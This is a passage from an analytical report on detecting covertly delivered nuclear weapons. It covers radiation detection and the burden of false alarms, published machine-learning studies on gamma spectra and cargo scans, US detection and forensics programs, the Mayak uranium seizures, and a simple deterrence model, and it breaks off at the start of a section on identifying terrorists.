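Part of the case for AI-driven missile defense also applies to detecting smuggled weapons. If AI makes military hardware much cheaper, as Pimpale expects, the savings should be largest for equipment made in small numbers. Radiation detectors seem to be one example. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) calls their development "bespoke and underfunded". Software that can tell a warhead from decoys might also be able to tell a weapon from ordinary cargo.

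But the software would have much less data to learn from when looking for a smuggled weapon. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI is well suited to finding mobile missile launchers because China parades them through Beijing, so analysts can collect images of them and data on their weight and speed. There are no such images of a smuggled nuclear weapon. Pimpale thinks radar satellites and underwater drones could expose submarines and mobile launchers, but he doesn't discuss smuggled weapons.

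Intercepting missiles and finding smuggled weapons are also hard for different reasons, so progress against missiles would not guarantee progress against smuggling. A missile launch is easy to see, and the defense then has at most about half an hour to intercept a known target. People searching for a smuggled weapon may have months, but they don't know whether there is one, and they have to rule out an enormous number of harmless things.

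### What detectors look for

Uranium, plutonium and other radioactive materials give off radiation as their unstable atoms decay. Much of it consists of gamma rays, which are photons, like light, but with far more energy. Detectors often rely on gamma rays because they are easier to detect than neutrons and penetrate further than alpha or beta radiation, so an instrument can register them from a distance (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026, *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*).

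Gamma rays can also be used to identify their source. An isotope is a version of an element with a particular number of neutrons, and each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector that measures the energy of each photon can produce a spectrum, a chart of how many photons arrived at each energy, whose peaks show which isotopes are present.

Identifying a material from its gamma-ray spectrum is difficult because a photon often leaves only part of its energy in the detector, which blurs the spectrum. Soil, concrete and other ordinary materials also emit gamma rays, so a detector registers a natural background even when nothing unusual is nearby.

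Inspectors can also examine a container with X-ray machines and similar scanners, which show the shape and density of the contents. The images may reveal an object that doesn't belong there, whether or not it is radioactive.

### Why most alarms are harmless

Some alarms are false alarms, caused by random fluctuations in background radiation. Others are nuisance alarms, in which the detector correctly registers radiation from something innocent, such as a medical isotope on its way to a hospital. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimates that about 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material travel for peaceful purposes each year, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). That is about 55,000 a day worldwide.

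As an invented example, suppose a country receives 10 million shipping containers a year and its detectors raise an alarm for 1% of the harmless ones. Officers would have to deal with about 100,000 false alarms a year, or about 270 a day. If the rate fell to 0.01%, they would have about 1,000 a year, or fewer than three a day.

If one of the 10 million containers held a nuclear weapon and the detectors flagged it, officers would have one real alarm among 100,000 harmless ones at the higher false-alarm rate, and one among 1,000 at the lower one. Even at the lower rate, any given alarm would almost certainly be harmless. An officer could work a whole career without seeing a real one, and would reasonably expect each new alarm to be harmless.

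If each alarm took an hour to resolve, fewer than 60 full-time officers could handle 100,000 a year. But an hour may not be enough to be sure a container holds no weapon, and unloading it takes much longer and holds up trade. A country could unload every flagged container if it had 1,000 alarms a year, but probably not if it had 100,000. Fewer harmless alarms would therefore let officers investigate each remaining one more thoroughly.

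Officials could reduce alarms by making the detectors less sensitive, but they would then miss more real threats. To improve on this, AI would have to reduce alarms from harmless sources without missing more real threats.

### Identifying the source of an alarm

Software that could reliably identify the isotope behind an alarm would let officers resolve most nuisance alarms quickly. Computers have done parts of this for decades, and Lalor and colleagues trace automatic peak-finding back to 1967. But they think the field has fallen behind image recognition, which advanced quickly after 2012, when a neural network (software that learns from examples) did unusually well after training on an enormous collection of labeled pictures. Researchers have no comparable collection of radiation measurements. Real measurements are slow and expensive to gather and label, so researchers often train the software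 on simulated spectra, and it then does worse on real ones.

Lalor and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried to close this gap. They trained a neural network on simulated spectra labeled by isotope, and it identified the correct isotope in 75% of measurements from a real detector. They then used unlabeled real measurements to train it to treat simulated and real spectra alike, which raised its accuracy to 90%.

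The method should suit ports, where detectors could collect unlabeled spectra all day. But if the software were 90% accurate on 100,000 alarms, it would misidentify the source of 10,000 of them. It might also do worse than 90%, because the mix of isotopes in real traffic can differ from the mix in a test. Lalor and colleagues list this among the reasons software trained on one set of spectra can fail on another. Large, representative collections of spectra were also still hard to produce in October 2026, according to *AI-Enhanced Radiation Classification in ROS* (2026), which contributes a new set covering seven isotopes.

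### Searching a city

Natural background radiation changes as a detector moves, so software that has learned what is normal in one district may raise false alarms in the next. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps relearning the normal background as the detector travels. On simulated and real measurements, the program matched or beat established methods while keeping false alarms low.

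Newer kinds of AI have not clearly done better. In *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026) turned radiation measurements into images and trained neural networks to read them. They used a public set of simulated drives, each about an hour long, through a city with commercial districts, a park, a bridge and a tunnel. They trained the networks on 300 drives, tested them on 300, and compared them with an older statistical method under three limits on false alarms. The table shows the results for their best network.

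| False alarms allowed | Sources the neural network found | Sources the older method found |
|---|---|---|
| Under one an hour | 43% | 42% |
| Under one every four hours | 21% | 33% |
| Under one every eight hours | 16% | 30% |

The neural network outperformed the older method only under the loosest limit on false alarms, and strict limits matter more in a large search. If 100 vehicles each raised one false alarm an hour, search teams would have 100 an hour to check across the city. If each vehicle raised one every eight hours, they would have 12 or 13 an hour. Under that stricter limit, the older method found nearly twice as many sources as the network.

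The percentages are weak evidence of how a real search would go. The sources in the test data were made hard to find so that better and worse methods would score differently, and all the data come from simulations. The 300 hours of driving is also little by the standards of modern AI, so much more training data might change the ranking.

### Reading cargo scans

Cargo scans have the same problem of missing examples. In *From Simulation to Real Scans*, Bueno Rodriguez, Hrytsiuk and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such examples. They used a scanner that relies on muons, particles that cosmic rays create high in the atmosphere and that constantly fall to the ground. Muons change direction slightly as they pass through matter, and dense materials made of heavy elements deflect them most. The scanner tracks each muon on its way in and out to build a picture of a sealed container.

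The software learned only from simulated scans of harmless cargo, in this case large tanks of liquid. It learned to reproduce a normal scan and flagged whatever it couldn't reproduce. It needed no examples of threats, which is an advantage in looking for a weapon that nobody has a picture of.

The researchers trained the main version on 147 simulated scenes with a single tank. They tested it on 29 harmless scenes and 20 containing hidden handguns, then on scenes with two tanks, which were not in its training data. A simple way of scoring the scans worked almost perfectly with one tank but did worse than chance with two. The researchers' own scoring method did much better with two tanks. The software also detected and located handguns in real scans of a sealed container.

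Every real scan contained guns, so the trial couldn't measure how often the software would raise an alarm over harmless cargo. The simulated tests were too small to measure it precisely. Clearing 29 out of 29 harmless scenes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the software's false-alarm rate was below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.01% would require about 30,000 harmless scans without a false alarm.

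Each scan also took an hour, so scanning the 10 million containers in the earlier example would take more than 1,100 scanners running day and night for a year. The method makes more sense as a second check on containers that set off an alarm, because a dozen scanners could handle 100,000 alarms a year.

Researchers have worked longer on software that reads X-ray images. According to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025), the software does not yet meet the needs of real inspection systems.

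### Combining evidence

A government can reduce some uncertainty by combining different kinds of evidence. If a radiation detector and an image scanner each raised an alarm for 1% of harmless containers, and for unrelated reasons, only 0.01% would set off both. That would cut 100,000 alarms to 1,000 without better software. The reduction would be smaller if the same harmless cargo tended to set off both machines, just as layers of missile defense gain less when they share a weakness. Requiring both alarms would also miss any weapon that set off only one machine, so officers would do better to use the second machine as one piece of evidence than to let it overrule the first.

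Allison and Herzog describe a successful use of machine learning in another part of nuclear monitoring. The organization that watches for nuclear tests uses it to combine data on vibrations in the ground, sound in the air and sea, and traces of radioactive material, which helps it distinguish a test from an earthquake. But it has a great many recorded earthquakes to learn from, and governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests. A system for finding smuggled weapons would have plenty of harmless traffic to learn from but no known case of a smuggled weapon.

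### The other layers

Intelligence could reduce false alarms more than better detectors would. Suppose a defector's report narrows the search from 10 million containers to 10,000. Detectors that raise an alarm for 1% of harmless containers would then produce 100 false alarms. Detectors with a hundredth of that false-alarm rate would produce 1,000 if they had to screen all 10 million.

AI may also help here. According to Allison and Herzog, intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. Such software is most useful against a state that is still buying the parts for a bomb. An established nuclear power already has its weapons, so it would make fewer purchases that could be noticed, though it would still need money, agents and a way to send them orders.

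The federal Securing the Cities program adds another layer by helping police and other local agencies in large American cities detect nuclear and radioactive material. The federal government also has national search teams, successors to the one it created after the 1974 bomb threat in Boston. A tip helps these teams a great deal too, because a city has far more places to search than a single building or ship.

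Guards, locks and careful accounting protect nuclear material at laboratories and depots. Because terrorists would have to steal or buy the material before smuggling it, these measures may be the best defense against them, but they would not stop a government from smuggling its own weapon.

The best public evidence on stolen and smuggled material is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which recorded 4,626 incidents of nuclear or other radioactive material outside official control between 1993 and 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, trafficking or malicious use was certain or likely in 359 of these, about 11 a year. It was absent or unlikely in 3,147, and the intent was unclear in the other 1,120. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributed the increase to late reports of earlier events. The long-term average is about 180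 a year.

Few of these incidents were related to weapons. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved only grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. The IAEA described most traffickers as opportunists with little planning or technical skill, though a few recent cases looked better organized.

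Three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2025). None of the three involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the authorities seized all the material, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary, *IAEAのインシデント及び不正取引データベース(ITDB)に係る2025年版ファクトシートの概要*.

These figures are somewhat reassuring about the black market, but governments report to the database voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. Nobody knows how many sales succeeded. A government that smuggled one of its own weapons would not report it, so the database provides almost no evidence about covert delivery by states.

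### American policy since 2004

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reported in 2004 that the United States had done little about the threat of clandestine nuclear attack. The board defined this as a nuclear or radiological attack by anyone, for any purpose, delivered by means other than military missiles or aircraft. In a passage that appears on the website OODA Loop, it noted "sporadic concern" since the 1950s and some ability since the early 1970s to deal with "certain very limited scenarios". Until very recently, it said, the country had in effect treated the threat as either too unlikely to worry about or impossible to do anything about.

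The attacks of September 11, 2001 had begun to change this, and the government was installing radiation detectors at ports and border crossings. In 2007 Congress went further and required foreign ports to scan every container bound for the United States with both radiation detectors and imaging machines before loading it onto a ship, to find a weapon before it reached an American harbor. The law set a 2012 deadline but allowed extensions, and the Department of Homeland Security has repeatedly extended the deadline and never met the requirement. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the department had made limited progress and had not analyzed whether scanning every container was feasible.

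Officials objected to the cost, the delays to trade and the need for other governments to cooperate. The number of alarms would make cooperation harder. If scanners flagged 1% of 10 million containers, foreign officials would have to investigate 100,000 alarms a year for the United States. American customs officers instead use shipping records to choose which containers to inspect more closely, and they screen cargo for radiation when it arrives.

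In the spending act that became law on April 30, 2026, Congress dismantled the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had coordinated much of this work. The office had bought detectors, funded research and trained local agencies. Its head from 2023 to 2025 argued in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* that the team was small but vital.

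According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), the act spread the office's work among seven parts of the department. Customs and Border Protection received the large detection systems, and the Secretary's office took over planning the national detection system. Securing the Cities and the training programs went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and research went to the department's science directorate. The Trump administration had wanted to put planning and research in a new office inside the cybersecurity agency.

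Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought the changes made some sense because customs officers already run the detectors at the border. But he expected the work to lose influence within the department because a civil-service coordinator has replaced the assistant secretary who led the office. He also noted that Congress had not yet rewritten the law that set up the office.

Congress moved about $374 million for 2026, compared with $409 million for the whole office in 2025. The money covers chemical and biological threats as well as nuclear ones. Trump's request for an extra $18 billion for Golden Dome was nearly 50 times the 2026 amount. The comparison is rough because other departments also fund detection, but the government is plainly putting less effort into stopping covert delivery than into stopping missiles.

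### How good detection would have to be

Detection doesn't have to be nearly as reliable as missile defense to be useful. A missile defense that stopped 30% of warheads would hardly matter to a large nuclear power, because the rest would still land. But suppose American searchers had an independent 30% chance of finding each smuggled weapon. A state that smuggled in ten would have a 97% chance of losing at least one, and a single discovery could expose the rest.

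The same 30% chance of detection would do much less against an anonymous attacker with a single weapon, who would get through 70% of the time. Whether those odds would deter a government depends on what it expects to happen if it is caught. It would also have to guess the odds, because it couldn't know how good the search was. Better AI would make guessing harder, since software can improve without any change visible to outsiders.

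AI could also help the smugglers. Allison and Herzog studied a related contest between states that build nuclear weapons in secret and the inspectors and intelligence agencies trying to catch them. They expect AI to improve concealment quickly and steadily, because companies are developing general-purpose models for commercial reasons. But detection tends to improve in jumps, usually after a crisis. For example, international inspectors gained wider powers only after Iraq's secret weapons program was discovered in 1991.

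In their model, detection starts well ahead, at 50 points to 20, and the two researchers examine how long the lead lasts. They assumed these numbers to compare possible futures, not to predict one. Moving a finished weapon is also a different task from building one in secret. But their description of detection fits the American border well. The government began buying detectors in large numbers only after September 11, and it closed the office in charge of them during a long period without an attack.

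A government that found a smuggled weapon intact could examine it for signs of who made it, but if the weapon detonated first, investigators would have only the debris to examine.

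## What nuclear forensics can establish

Nobody has yet had to use debris to identify who carried out a nuclear attack. Laboratories have had far more practice with nuclear material that police seized before anyone could use it. In the best-documented case, laboratories dated one sample of uranium to within a month and, according to officials, traced the uranium to a single Russian plant, but who stole it remained unknown.

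Both kinds of work are nuclear forensics, and both go through the same stages.

| Stage | Seized material | Debris after an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Police secure the material, its packaging and anything found with it | Teams gather fallout from the ground, and aircraft sample the air |
| Measurement | Isotopes, impurities, the shape of the grains, the date of last purification | Unspent nuclear fuel and the new radioactive atoms that the explosion created |
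| Comparison | Samples from known plants and from earlier seizures | Records of past nuclear tests and calculations of how different devices behave |
| Judgment, with a stated confidence | Type of material, likely use, possible plants, age | Type of material, size of the explosion, broad kind of device, sometimes a likely source |

### What an explosion destroys and creates

Seized nuclear material is still in the form its maker gave it, and there are usually people to question. An explosion destroys the packaging, the fingerprints and the texture of the material, and mixes the weapon's residue with soil and debris from buildings.

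A nuclear explosion also produces evidence about the weapon. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave behind lighter radioactive atoms, known as fission products, in proportions that depend partly on the fuel. Recordings of the flash and shock help experts estimate the size of the explosion. Weapons experts can then infer the broad type of device. A sophisticated design would point toward an established nuclear power, although a terrorist group might have stolen the weapon.

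Scientists have far fewer chances to practice on debris than on seized material. In 2014, 16 laboratories analyzed uranium of unknown origin in an international exercise, according to *Gamma spectrometry in the ITWG CMX-4 exercise*. No comparable exercise exists for debris from a real explosion. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since China did in 1980, and underground tests release little debris, if any.

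The closest precedent for an unclaimed nuclear explosion is a double flash, typical of a nuclear test, that an American satellite recorded over the ocean south of Africa in September 1979. Air Force planes searched for debris and found none. A White House panel decided that the flash had probably not come from a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts thought it had, and some suspected Israel. The question has never been settled. A weapon that went off in a city would leave plenty of debris for investigators to measure.

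### From a sample to a source

Investigators can answer the simplest questions about seized material within minutes. When Moldovan police brought in a suspicious sample in June 2011, the biochemist Ionel Balan took two readings with a small radiation detector, looked them up in a reference manual, and saw at once that the sample was enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium.

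Enrichment is one of the few measurements that scientists can interpret on its own, because it indicates what the uranium was for. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons generally use about 90%.

Scientists can also work out when somebody last purified the material. Varga, Nicholl and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement of the 231Pa/235U ratio for the age determination of uranium materials*, describe one method. Uranium-235 decays very slowly, and its decay eventually produces protactinium-231. Purification removes the protactinium, which then builds up again at a known rate. For uranium less than a few centuries old, the sum is simple:

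protactinium-231 atoms ÷ uranium-235 atoms ≈ decay rate × years since purification

About one uranium-235 atom in a billion decays into protactinium each year. After ten years there is roughly one protactinium atom for every 100 million uranium-235 atoms, and after twenty years there are two. Laboratories can measure these tiny amounts and calculate when the uranium was last purified, which may be years before it was stolen or sold.

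Most other clues mean little by themselves. *Development of a versatile sample preparation method*, a paper on measuring rare elements in uranium, says that a few properties directly indicate a material's use, but scientists can interpret most only by comparing them with other samples or data. For example, investigators can't use a pattern of impurities to identify a material's source until they have a matching pattern on file.

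*Basic characterization of highly enriched uranium by gamma spectrometry* describes three levels of forensic work. Categorization identifies the general kind of material. Characterization measures its properties in detail. Full attribution traces it to the place where its owner lost control of it, which may be possible only if the laboratory has suitable reference knowledge, however good its instruments are.

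### Three seizures, one plant

In May 1999 Bulgarian border guards seized a few grams of highly enriched uranium. French police seized a smaller amount in Paris in July 2001, and the sample that Balan tested turned up in Moldova in 2011. The case is a standard example in nuclear forensics, and an overview of the field by Keegan, Kristo and colleagues opens with the Bulgarian seizure.

FBI agents flew the Moldovan sample to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which keeps a classified library of nuclear particles from around the world. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an investigative news organization, Livermore concluded in a preliminary report that Russia had made the uranium and that it closely resembled the material from Bulgaria and France. Unnamed American officials said that the uranium's isotopes and other evidence pointed to Mayak, a closed nuclear complex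 in the Ural Mountains.

The packaging also matched, as did the enrichment of the first two samples, at 72.65% and 72.57%. A list of seizures compiled by Lyudmila Zaitseva and published by the Center gives the enrichment for 13 other cases between 1992 and 2010, all of them either at most 36% or above 87%. Because the two samples agree to within a tenth of a percentage point, in a range where none of the other 13 falls, they very probably have a common source.

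Livermore dated the Bulgarian sample to October 30, 1993, give or take a month. Russia was then in political turmoil, and some nuclear plants had stopped paying their guards and had no computerized record of what they held.

Police and prosecutors supplied the evidence about the people involved. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a network of European research institutes, investigators of the Paris seizure found criminal connections to Moldova and Romania. France, Moldova and Romania prosecuted seven people, all of whom officials regarded as minor figures.

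Much of this account relies on anonymous officials, and the laboratory reports are confidential. But Patrick Grant, one of Livermore's lead investigators, said publicly that the findings from Paris "correlate very well" with those from Bulgaria. In 2011, The Moscow Times' *Officials Say Crime Ring Has Uranium* also cited American and UN officials who said that the Moldovan sample came from Russian enrichment facilities and matched an earlier seizure.

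The laboratories could not determine how much more uranium the thieves had. The Paris seller offered 30 kg. A Moldovan investigator said the 2011 sample was to be the first part of a 10 kg sale. Moldovan prosecutors thought members of the ring still had 1 kg in another country. American intelligence agencies came to believe that thieves had taken enough for a bomb.

The forensic evidence also fits a smaller theft. Grant and colleagues wrote that the Bulgarian container resembled those in which Russian plants keep samples of each production run. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, could imagine somebody sweeping hundreds of these samples into a suitcase. Three hundred samples of ten grams each would total 3 kg, well short of what the Paris seller advertised. Identical samples show that the uranium came from one stockpile, but not how much of that stockpile went missing.

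As of 2015, nobody in the West knew who held the rest, if there was any. Russia would have been best placed to settle this from its own records, but it had not provided the information or acknowledged that anything was missing.

### From a plant to a person

The Mayak case shows that tracing nuclear material to its source doesn't establish who is responsible. Western officials were confident that the uranium came from a Russian state plant, but they blamed thieves rather than the Russian government. The isotopes would have been the same if an official had sold the uranium on orders from Moscow. Western officials inferred theft from the small amounts, the amateurish sellers and the poor state of Russian security in 1993.

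After a nuclear explosion, identifying the source of the material would also not establish who ordered the attack. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* (2021) argues that forensics must do more than identify where material came from if the United States is to use it to threaten states that help terrorists. Investigators would also have to distinguish material that a government handed over from material that it lost. Isotopes show how a plant made the uranium or plutonium, but not whether a government handed it over. To establish that, investigators would need intercepted messages, defectors, financial records or a captured agent.

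If an established nuclear power delivered a weapon covertly, investigators would start with a short list of suspects, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Few people think anyone could steal a modern warhead and set it off, so if the debris pointed to a finished weapon of one country's design, theft would be a much weaker explanation than it was for a few grams of Mayak uranium. Investigators would still have to rule out an officer acting without orders, and whether to blame the government would remain a political decision.

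Ruling out countries may be quicker than identifying the weapon's source. According to a 2010 National Academies study cited in The National Interest, leaders would ask soon after an explosion, "Was it ours?" The United States could answer that better than any other question about the source, because it has complete records of its own weapons. It could rule out allies in much the same way if they shared their data. For a hostile country's weapons, American scientists would have to rely on whatever their intelligence agencies had collected.

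### What machine learning adds

Machine learning already helps with the measurement stage. *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (Emmons, Truax and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lists the isotopes in a complicated radioactive sample. The data were about 1,600 gamma-ray spectra measured in forensic research at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where the team works. They covered 65 isotopes, and a typical sample contained about nine.

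Human analysts first located and fitted the peaks in each spectrum. The software then learned to list isotopes from these peaks, and Emmons and colleagues compared its lists with those of a standard commercial program. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of isotopes present that a program found with the share of its listed isotopes that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| | Isotopes found | Listed isotopes that were correct | F1 |
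|---|---|---|---|
| Best machine-learning model, test data | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Commercial program, full data set | 96% | 75% | 0.84 |
| Best machine-learning model, 123 newer spectra | 92% | 92% | 0.92 |
| Commercial program, 123 newer spectra | 97% | 68% | 0.80 |

The learned model's whole advantage is that it lists fewer isotopes that aren't in the sample. On the newer spectra, the commercial program found more of the real ones. At those rates, for a sample with nine isotopes, the commercial program would list nearly all nine and about four false ones, while the learned model would list about eight and usually no more than one false isotope. An analyst can strike out a false entry more easily than notice a missing one, so the two programs would work best together.

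Emmons and colleagues also measured how much each peak contributed to the models' predictions. One isotope they examined, niobium-97, has a half-life of about 72 minutes and usually appears because zirconium-97 is decaying into it. The model had learned to use peaks from both, which is some assurance that its predictions reflected physics rather than accidents in the data.

The model was generally less accurate on rarer isotopes, some of which appeared in only about 1% of the spectra. Several of its errors on the newer spectra involved a combination of isotopes that appeared fewer than ten times in its training data.

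Other software tries to identify how a material was made. *Model editing for distribution shifts in uranium oxide morphological analysis* (Brown, Nizinski and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that does this for uranium powders using electron-microscope images, since different chemical processes leave grains of different shapes. The powders came from five processes and comprised three oxides. The network identified the correct process in 97.9% of the images set aside for checking.

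The network did worse on powders that had aged in storage and on images from a different microscope. Retraining one of its layers on some of the new images helped considerably with the aged powders but only modestly with the second microscope. One group of aged samples remained difficult, and Brown and colleagues suspected this was because a different scientist had taken the pictures. A real investigation would involve unfamiliar samples, instruments and people at once.

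Some research more directly addresses where a material came from. *High-Accuracy and Efficient Classification of Uranium Slag by Origin and Category* describes software that sorts waste from uranium processing by its source. *Interpretable machine learning models classify minerals via spectroscopy* describes a program that identifies uranium minerals within seconds on an ordinary laptop. The program learned general chemical features from a patchwork of published measurements, so it doesn't need a complete reference library. This is an advance for a field short of data, but identifying a mineral is not enough to identify the mine or country it came from.

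The main limit on this work is a lack of reference data. Researchers who publish train their software on samples that their own laboratories can make or buy. The most useful samples would come from other countries' weapons plants, and governments that have such samples keep them secret. Livermore's classified library may allow much better software than the published kind, but outsiders cannot check. Advances in AI would help far more with reading spectra quickly than with identifying material from a plant that nobody has sampled.

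### Why a confident match is not proof

A program's 99% match score reflects how a sample compares with its training examples. A program trained to recognize uranium from five plants may match a sample from a sixth to one of those five, with a high score, because its training data gave no indication that a sixth plant existed.

Small test sets add a different uncertainty. *Classifier uncertainty* (2020) discusses a forensic method for judging whether cocaine is of high purity. The method correctly identified every high-purity sample and six of the eight low-purity ones (75%). With only eight samples, the true rate for low-purity cocaine could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% and 97%, by a standard calculation. A judge who knew this would be more hesitant to rely on the method.

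Nuclear forensics has the same problem, but worse. Based on the published rates, one of the 65 isotopes in the Pacific Northwest study seems to have appeared in only four of the 123 newer spectra, so a single miss would cut the model's success rate on that isotope from 100% to 75%. There could be no examples at all for a foreign warhead.

Investigators have to weigh even a well-tested match against everything else they know. As a hypothetical example, suppose a test links debris to country A 95% of the time when the material came from A, and 5% of the time when it came from somewhere else. The effect of a match depends on how strongly investigators suspected A beforehand.

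| Probability that A was the source, before the test | Probability after the test points to A |
|---|---|
| 2% | 28% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

With the same laboratory result, A is an unlikely source in the first row and a very likely one in the last. Scientists can report how strongly the evidence favors A over the alternatives, but to calculate the probability that A was the source, they also need a judgment from intelligence and police work. That probability would still not show who used the material.

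The intelligence agencies that would combine these strands also use "high confidence" in a special sense, to describe the quality of the information behind a judgment. In their 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, the American agencies warned that a high-confidence judgment could still be wrong.

### Minutes for a missile, weeks for a smuggled bomb

A missile's launch site largely settles who was responsible before the warhead lands. Forensic answers come much more slowly.

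| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Satellites and radars detect a North Korean launch | Within a minute |
| The warhead reaches Boston | About 40 minutes |
| US government publicly confirms that North Korea's 2006 explosion was nuclear, from air samples | 7 days |
| President Truman announces the first Soviet nuclear test, detected from debris in 1949 | 25 days |
| Laboratories reach high-confidence conclusions about a source | Weeks to several months, or longer |

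The two test announcements are only a rough guide, since officials knew the results before they published them. The questions were also simpler, because North Korea had announced its test and in 1949 only one American rival was close to having a bomb. Radioactive debris would be easier to collect in a city than from the air thousands of miles away, but identifying who smuggled in the weapon would take more than confirming that an explosion was nuclear.

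The longer estimates come from people who follow the field. The National Interest warned that leaders would want to respond, and the public would expect a response, long before an analysis taking weeks was finished. According to an article in Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, high-confidence conclusions "could take several months or longer". That article relied on trafficking figures from 2006, and methods have improved since, though it is uncertain how much they would help in a real emergency.

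Scientists would probably know the size of the explosion and the type of fuel well before they could suggest a source, and they might be able to rule out American weapons early. For days or weeks, a president would have only partial technical findings, which might change, alongside whatever the intelligence agencies had heard.

### The American program since 2010

In 2010 the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, called American nuclear forensics capabilities "fragile, under resourced and, in some respects, deteriorating", according to BusinessGhana's *US Needs Nuclear Forensics*. Most of the skills were at the laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons, and the council warned that those skills would decline without strong leadership, planning and money.

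The National Academies returned to the subject in 2021 with *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence*, the public summary of a classified report. The reviewers thought the government had neglected a capability it once had. They wanted faster results, more effort to recruit and keep experts, and clearer leadership across the agencies involved. The summary leaves out most of the evidence for these judgments because the full report is secret. Its criticisms closely resemble those of 2010, so the earlier warning evidently had too little effect.

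Responsibility has become clearer since 2021, when the government moved coordination of nuclear forensics from the Department of Homeland Security to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads. Because of that move, the forensic work was not part of the 2026 breakup of Homeland Security's weapons-of-mass-destruction office.

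Congress gave NNSA's forensic operations $62.9 million in both 2025 and 2026, a small cut after inflation. For 2027 the administration requested $83.3 million, about a third more, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Citing other priorities, it also proposed cutting forensic research from $37.8 million in 2026 to $30 million in 2027 and keeping it below the 2026 level until at least 2031. Operations and research together would rise from about $101 million to $113 million.

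To address the complaint about speed, the Department of Energy plans to turn laboratory instruments into tools that teams can use in the field, so that useful information is available much sooner after an explosion. It also plans to train more responders at the national laboratories and collect ground debris faster. Another aim for 2027 is to make its method for assessing an exploded device "fully operationalized", which implies that it wasn't yet.

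NNSA is also expanding the National Nuclear Materials Archive, its collection of new and historical samples, which should ease the shortage of reference data. The additions will include fuels for new kinds of reactor, so that laboratories can recognize them if authorities seize them. The archive will grow fastest in materials that American scientists can obtain, so the additions will help less in investigating a hostile country's weapon.

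As of July 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The armed services committees of both houses had backed the full request for the account that includes forensics. The House Appropriations Committee, which handles the funding itself, had proposed 17% less for NNSA as a whole than the administration requested. At an April hearing, some senators had asked about cuts to the agency's nonproliferation budget and staff.

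Staffing and training remain a weakness in the meantime. The emergency teams that would respond to a nuclear incident postponed some training in 2026, and the department did not expect them to return to full readiness until around spring 2027.

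## Whether attribution would deter

Investigators can trace a smuggled weapon only after they find it or it explodes, but deterrence depends on what the attacker's leaders expect beforehand. To be deterred, they would have to think that the victim might well identify them and would then punish them severely.

### The condition for deterrence

A government that weighs costs against gains will hold back from an anonymous attack if

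chance that the victim identifies it × chance that the victim then retaliates × cost of retaliation > gain from the attack

Suppose the attacker's leaders see a 0.5 chance that the victim would identify them and a 0.6 chance that it would then retaliate. Their chance of suffering retaliation is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Whether a 30% risk is enough to stop them depends on how much they value their country and their own survival compared with a successful attack. In the table, these values are 100 and 10. All the numbers are invented.

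| Situation | Chance of identification | Chance of retaliation after that | Cost of retaliation | Expected cost | More than the gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation means ruin | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Retaliation means ruin, but the investigation will probably fail | 0.2 | 0.6 | 100 | 12 | Yes |
| Retaliation means sanctions | 0.95 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.3 | No |
| Retaliation means ruin, but the leaders expect to lose 80 of their 100 anyway | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20 | 6 | No |

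In the second row, the leaders would probably get away with the attack, but the 12% chance of ruin still outweighs what they would gain. In the third row, the victim would almost certainly identify them, but the penalty is too mild to deter them.

The fourth row matters most if missile defense works. A state whose missiles have become useless may expect to lose its independence whatever it does, leaving it less to lose from retaliation. Even so, an anonymous explosion would not win it any concessions.

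The condition depends on the attacker's own estimates. Leaders who trust their intelligence service too much might put the chance of identification at 0.05 when it is 0.9. They would then expect a loss of 3 instead of 54, and might attack. The condition also leaves out the chance that searchers find the weapon before it is used, which would add to the attacker's risk.

### How often investigators identify terrorists

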